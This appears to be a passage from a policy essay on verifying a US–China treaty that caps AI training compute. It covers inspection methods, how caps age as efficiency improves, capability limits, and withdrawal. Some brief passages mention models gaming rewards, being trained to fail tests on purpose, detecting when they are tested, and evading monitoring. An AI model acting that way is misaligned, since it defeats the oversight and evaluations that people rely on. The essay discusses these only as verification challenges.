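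Power meters could then help check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, but they are a poor check on their own. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a power reading could fail to rule out, and took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the reading could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so it set no useful limit. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work, and under the tightest conditions.

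Physical inspections would support all the other steps, since someone has to count the chips and check that nobody has tampered with the recorders. Inspectors could also simply check whether chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a data centre as the last resort when every other method leaves doubt. A shutdown reveals almost nothing about the owner's secrets, but it stops any useful work, so governments would accept it only for chips they could spare.

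Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people rather than equipment: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These three layers are the closest to being ready. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 1,000 people know and each independently has a 0.3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If only 50 know, because AI does most of the work, the chance is 14%.

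The other three layers use security features in chips, recorders on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around all three until engineers had made substantial progress. Work in 2026 has produced more detailed designs and some discouraging measurements, but no complete system that has survived a serious attempt to defeat it.

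### Long runs and random checks

Inspectors have until a forbidden training run ends to find it. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, the rate used in the earlier table of training times, but real training runs are less efficient. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

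| Training compute | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 operations | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Newer chips are faster and would shorten all these times, but under a cap of 10^26 operations, inspectors would still have weeks or months to notice a violation at a site they already knew about. Under the cap of 10^24 proposed by Scher and colleagues, they would have hours at the largest sites. That cap is also below the range Baker and colleagues set out to cover, thousands of chips running for several months. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. The strictest proposed limit would therefore need more precise monitoring than the six layers are designed to provide.

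The measurements by Kimpson and colleagues support the same conclusion. If their best figure of 5.9% held for a whole site of 100,000 chips, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to that of 5,900 chips. That many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^26 operations, but five days to perform 10^24.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country misused 1% of its declared chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99^300). The result is almost the same whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or ten million, so random checks would be practical even for a very large industry.

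If a country misuses 1% of its chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. This figure assumes that the country doesn't know which chips the inspectors will choose, that a check always recognises misuse, and that the country misuses a large enough share of its chips. If each check recognises misuse only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 78%. If the country misuses 0.1% of its chips, 300 perfect checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

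These checks cannot detect undeclared chips, however many are done, because inspectors can choose only from the list they have. Finding one secret data centre would prove that a government cheated, but inspecting declared ones cannot prove that it has no secret site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges for AI treaties. Gaps in public records, rather than secret stockpiles, probably account for most of the chips without a known owner. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are hundreds of thousands or millions of these chips, and 100,000 in one place could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

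### What inspectors could not see

All these methods work best on the training of a very large new model, which needs expensive chips, a lot of power and time. Once training ends, most of these signs disappear. The owner then has a file that can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, and a hospital or an army can use the same file.

Researchers can learn something about a finished model by running it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes a set of simulated crises in which all five models tested showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate. But a foreign inspector could repeat such a test only if the owner handed over the real military model, and would then have to rule out that the model behaved differently outside the test. Handing over the model would also let the owner's rival study how it makes decisions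 in a war.

A software upgrade to a missile defence would be just as hard to verify, because it wouldn't show up in satellite images. A rival might learn something by watching a missile test, but the owner could do much of the work on the upgrade in simulations. To verify a limit, inspectors would have to read the software that controls the country's defences, which would also show them how to defeat those defences. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, no government would agree to such inspections.

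These obstacles strengthen the case for limiting large-scale training instead. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules their methods might support, but caution that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Inspectors would have visited the sites of tremors to see whether a test or an earthquake had caused them. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about other matters, such as what inspectors could do when they arrived.

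An example shows why experts could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose a country has 50 unexplained tremors a year, and ten of them are secret nuclear tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three visits have a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have an 81% chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances are 6% and 14%. A seismologist can improve these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but cannot say whether a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter a government, or how much spying is acceptable in exchange for an 81% chance of finding a test.

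Daley draws three warnings from this history. The first is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do intelligence work, and how a leading company organises its research.

A second problem is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. AI can find a forbidden training run in data in which a human analyst would see nothing, but it can also find sensitive information there. A series of harmless reports on chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments and when its next model is due. Governments would also have to consider what future systems could learn from data that inspectors had already stored. AI makes cheating easier to detect but also makes the secrets more valuable, so it could either widen or eliminate the range of conditions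 under which an agreement is possible.

Daley's third warning, drawn from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate. Opponents of a complete test ban could point to a real method of muffling explosions and assume the conditions in which it worked best. Supporters stressed how difficult the method was to use and what would happen to a country caught using it. Both sides had technical arguments, but the evidence did not determine how much risk to accept.

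These problems can form a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the treaty in the other country use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. New monitoring technology can speed up the loop if each improvement gives the inspected government a new reason to fear spying.

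The loop can be avoided. The sensor for the 1987 treaty interrupted a similar one by showing inspectors what they needed to know and little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. Daley notes that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state.

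Specialists disagree about whether better verification equipment would help much. Panda writes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. Coe and Vaynman would attribute much of the political difficulty to the trade-off between verification and security, because sceptics in one country demand inspections that the other cannot safely accept. If they are right, equipment that protected secrets would also make the politics easier, though Panda's view implies that governments might still refuse to use it.

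Inspectors also have to detect violations early. Daley points out that if they discover a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore proposes monitoring training while it is under way, allowing inspectors to challenge suspicious activity quickly, and having the parties agree in advance on penalties that grow with the violation.

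Daley and Baker both think the technical work should begin before governments are ready to sign an agreement. Baker suggests starting with a limited verification system that governments could expand, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Daley proposes that engineers, companies and intelligence agencies test what each method detects and what confidential information it reveals, beginning with separate national exercises if necessary. He cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. At that pace, a similar effort for AI that started now would finish in the mid-2040s.

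## Whether the limits would last

Even if inspectors could confirm that both governments were obeying a cap on training compute, the cap would restrain them less each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The ABM Treaty's limits weakened more slowly, because a hundred of the best interceptors it allowed could still stop only about a hundred incoming warheads, while there is no comparable limit on how capable a model can be trained with a fixed amount of compute.

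### How a fixed cap ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many AI tests into a single scale to compare models released years apart. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table applies that rate to a cap of 10^26 operations. Its last column uses the realistic chip speed from the earlier calculation, at which 10,000 H100 chips perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

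| Years after signing | What a run at the original cap is worth, in operations at signing | Cap that would hold ability at its original level | H100 chips that could reach the lowered cap in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

If the parties left the cap unchanged, a permitted run would be worth 6 times as much after one year, 36 times after two and 216 times after three. If they cut the cap to match, inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Ten thousand H100s, enough to detect by satellite, cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. After three years of cuts, the equivalent group would be 46 chips, which cost about $1.4 million and fit in a server room. Each cut would also outlaw training that had been legal the year before, so the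 affected companies would have a reason to fight it.

Nobody knows the right rate for the cuts. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of threefold improvement a year, which gives a factor of 27 over three years instead of 216. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition program of 2012 had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 16 months and grows less than fivefold in three years. A treaty that scheduled its cuts in advance could therefore make them far too large or too small. If it lowered the cap sixfold a year while methods improved only threefold, the largest permitted run after three years would match a run at signing that used an eighth of the compute allowed then. If the cap fell threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, it would match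 a run that used eight times the compute allowed at signing.

Efficiency gains could also speed up after signing. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed. If efficiency gains did the same, the 216-fold increase would arrive after 18 months. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the top of METR's range as three times the speed. If efficiency gains sped up that much, the increase would arrive after a year.

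The table may overstate the problem, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Developers under a cap would gain nothing from methods that help only above it, so a low cap should lose effectiveness more slowly than a high one. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale matters little for progress that companies measure every few months. But it matters more for an estimate like Ho and colleagues', which covers years when the largest runs were also growing.

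### What a compute cap misses

A cap of 10^26 operations might restrict very little even on the day it took effect. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it supported a Californian AI law, but has proposed 10^25 since June. According to McCandlish, relying on 10^26 alone had left OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 outside regulation.

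Companies had expected their models to grow faster. Early in 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but that its future models would be much bigger. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, and GPT-5 would have used 10^27 operations if that trend had continued. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that GPT-5 instead used less compute than its predecessor for its initial training, partly because researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute.

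Many of those cheaper ways come after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the two stages using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with each finished model's score on Anthropic's internal capability index.

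| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss before later training, so that training accounts for most of the 22-point gap between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which depend on later training.

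A treaty could count reinforcement learning towards its cap, and the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit for it. That limit would be harder to enforce than one on pretraining, because a developer can do reinforcement learning in short pieces on an existing model.

### Limits on ability and on research

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better pretraining methods would not loosen such a limit, because a company that found a better method would reach the limit with less compute.

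The limit ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. By the figures in the table, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Comparing countries would also be difficult because, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss depends on the text a company uses and on how its software divides words into pieces.

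A treaty could instead limit what a finished model can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a treaty had banned models above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this one was legal. The tests had too few tasks that the model could not do, and METR (2026) had acknowledged this shortage about a week before the model's release.

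A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but that their doubling time changed by less than 10%. The measure may therefore be more useful for deciding how often to revise a cap than for setting one.

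Rivals would also have a reason to cheat on the tests. A government could submit a weakened copy of its model, or train the model to fail particular tasks. Kaplan notes that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. And a test can't show that a model is too capable until its owner has trained it, and by then copies may exist.

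Kaplan would combine several weaker checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. A treaty could use the same combination with a compute cap, the only limit that inspectors can check before a model exists.

Another option is to slow the research that makes caps obsolete. A cap on single training runs leaves companies free to run thousands of small experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues for limiting research compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. On that formula, cutting research compute by 90% would slow progress to about 35% of its previous speed. Efficiency would then grow about 1.9-fold a year instead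 of sixfold, or about 7-fold over three years instead of 216-fold.

AI could undo the cut by doing more of the research. In the same formula, making research labour about seven times as productive would restore the original speed. Anthropic's staff estimate that their best internal model already raises their productivity by more than this, though the company as a whole has sped up much less.

Companies could also relabel their experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of the work such a cap would count. They would exempt narrow safety research, narrow product development and use by outside customers, and would rather count too much than too little. They add that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but would leave the company no spare compute for making its models safer.

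### Companies and countries outside the treaty

Governments that signed an AI treaty would be making promises on behalf of private companies, whereas the ABM Treaty limited only weapons that its signatories owned. In Daley's design, national laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A company that disliked those laws could quickly move its staff and a copy of its best model to another country, but moving 100,000 chips would be harder.

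Article X of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* barred both parties from taking on international obligations that conflicted with it. A similar rule for AI would also have to cover commercial contracts, because Chinese companies already rent American chips in other countries.

Open-weight models would give countries outside the treaty a head start. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models, and a treaty could stop companies from publishing new ones but could not recall those already published. Later training can add a lot to a model even when its pretraining hardly changes, as the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and o3 shows. A country with a published model and a modest number of chips could therefore keep improving it while the treaty limited the United States and China.

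How fast such a country could catch up depends on how much it had been learning from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this for China, whose models are about seven months behind. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. One estimate is that China recovers half of that through distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese companies also save money by waiting for others to prove which methods work. If the leaders stopped, countries behind them would have less to copy.

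A treaty would therefore also slow countries outside it, but not stop them. The leaders' existing models would stay on sale, so distillers could still collect their answers. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. The leaders' models would also be frozen, so at the sixfold rate, a country with a hundredth of their compute could match them after about two and a half years of better methods. Catching up would take much longer if most of those methods had come from American and Chinese companies that had since stopped looking for them.

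Few countries would have to join at first if members controlled the chip supply. A country needs thousands of advanced chips to compete, and TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands could refuse to supply countries outside the treaty. China claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a party, so the United States might have to reach TSMC through its own export rules. Supply controls would not affect chips already sold, so countries that host large data centres would also have to join. Daley acknowledges that an agreement between only the United States and China would not work because it would leave out these hosts.

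More countries and organisations would be able to carry out a dangerous training run as methods improved. The parties could ignore most of the world while such a run took 10,000 chips, but if 46 were enough, almost any country, and many companies and universities, could afford one. Refusing to sell new chips would then have little effect, and the treaty would need either nearly universal membership or some other defence against what outsiders built.

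### Leaving with six months' notice

The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. That was short compared with the time needed to build a national missile defence, but six months is a long time in AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If the best model could complete 27-hour tasks when a government gave notice, a model that could complete 86-hour tasks might exist by the time the withdrawal took effect.

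METR's trend may exaggerate how much the departing state would gain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests use tidy problems with checkable answers, and that the length of the real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October. Still, OpenAI's figures show substantial progress. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

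A state that left the treaty after several years might also advance faster than the trend. If researchers had kept improving their methods while the cap on training stayed fixed, the state would have methods it had never used at full scale. If those methods had improved sixfold each year for two years, its first unrestricted run would be 36 times as effective as a run of the same size at signing. This is a further argument for limiting research, since a treaty that capped only training could end in a sudden jump in capability.

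A state would need chips, electricity, engineers and usually an existing model to break out of the limits, and the United States and China have all of these. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about a month on 100,000 H100s. A state that had secretly kept a better model could break out faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the newest was much more capable than its best public one. Each side would therefore have to declare its unreleased models before a treaty took effect, and neither could be sure that the other's list was complete.

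The most important factor is the head start, the time between one side's first forbidden training run and the other side's response. If the complying side took a month to detect the run and two more to restart its own programme, a rival on METR's trend could multiply the length of the tasks its models can complete by about 1.8 in those three months. A notice period for withdrawal helps only if the departing state obeys the treaty until the period ends. A government that believed its survival was at stake might start forbidden training on the day it announced its withdrawal, or earlier.

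Custody of chips would directly lengthen the time needed for breakout. If inspectors kept nine-tenths of a country's chips sealed or disconnected, a run that took one month would take ten. But a government could send soldiers to seize chips stored on its own territory, so custody there would do more to reveal a breakout than to prevent one. Storing the chips abroad would be safer but much harder to negotiate. It would also slow the honest side's response, unless both sides could recover their chips at the same time.

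A revisable cap would reduce the jump at the end by keeping the permitted level of ability close to the original one. Reviews every five years, as under the ABM Treaty, would come too late. If methods improved sixfold a year, a permitted run would be nearly 8,000 times as effective by the first review. The parties could make the cap fall automatically every six months unless both agreed to stop it. That would prevent delays in lowering the cap, but the cap could still be set at the wrong level if the parties misjudged how fast methods were improving.

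A standing commission could correct the estimate. The ABM Treaty's commission was already supposed to consider "changes in the strategic situation" that affected the treaty, and an AI commission would need to do this every few months with recent data. The companies have those data and do not want to share them. McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report partly because, he said, the evidence was "commercially sensitive", according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Companies would resist more strongly if the commission had Chinese members. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss figures, which suggests that companies will release some useful numbers, at least when they choose which ones.

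Pressure to leave the treaty could build even if nobody cheated. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new signs that China is catching up, many of them misleading. A government worried by such signs could leave over a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough. A commission that could check the rumour within days would help prevent this.

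The parties could also agree in advance on what happens if one of them leaves or cheats. One option is to let the other side lift its limits as soon as it receives notice of withdrawal, so that the departing state gains no head start. This would deter a government that hoped to get ahead, but it would make the treaty fragile, because a notice meant as a bargaining threat would restart the race immediately. A slower sequence would give the threatening government time to change its mind. The parties could begin with urgent inspections, then release some chips from custody, and only later end the cap.
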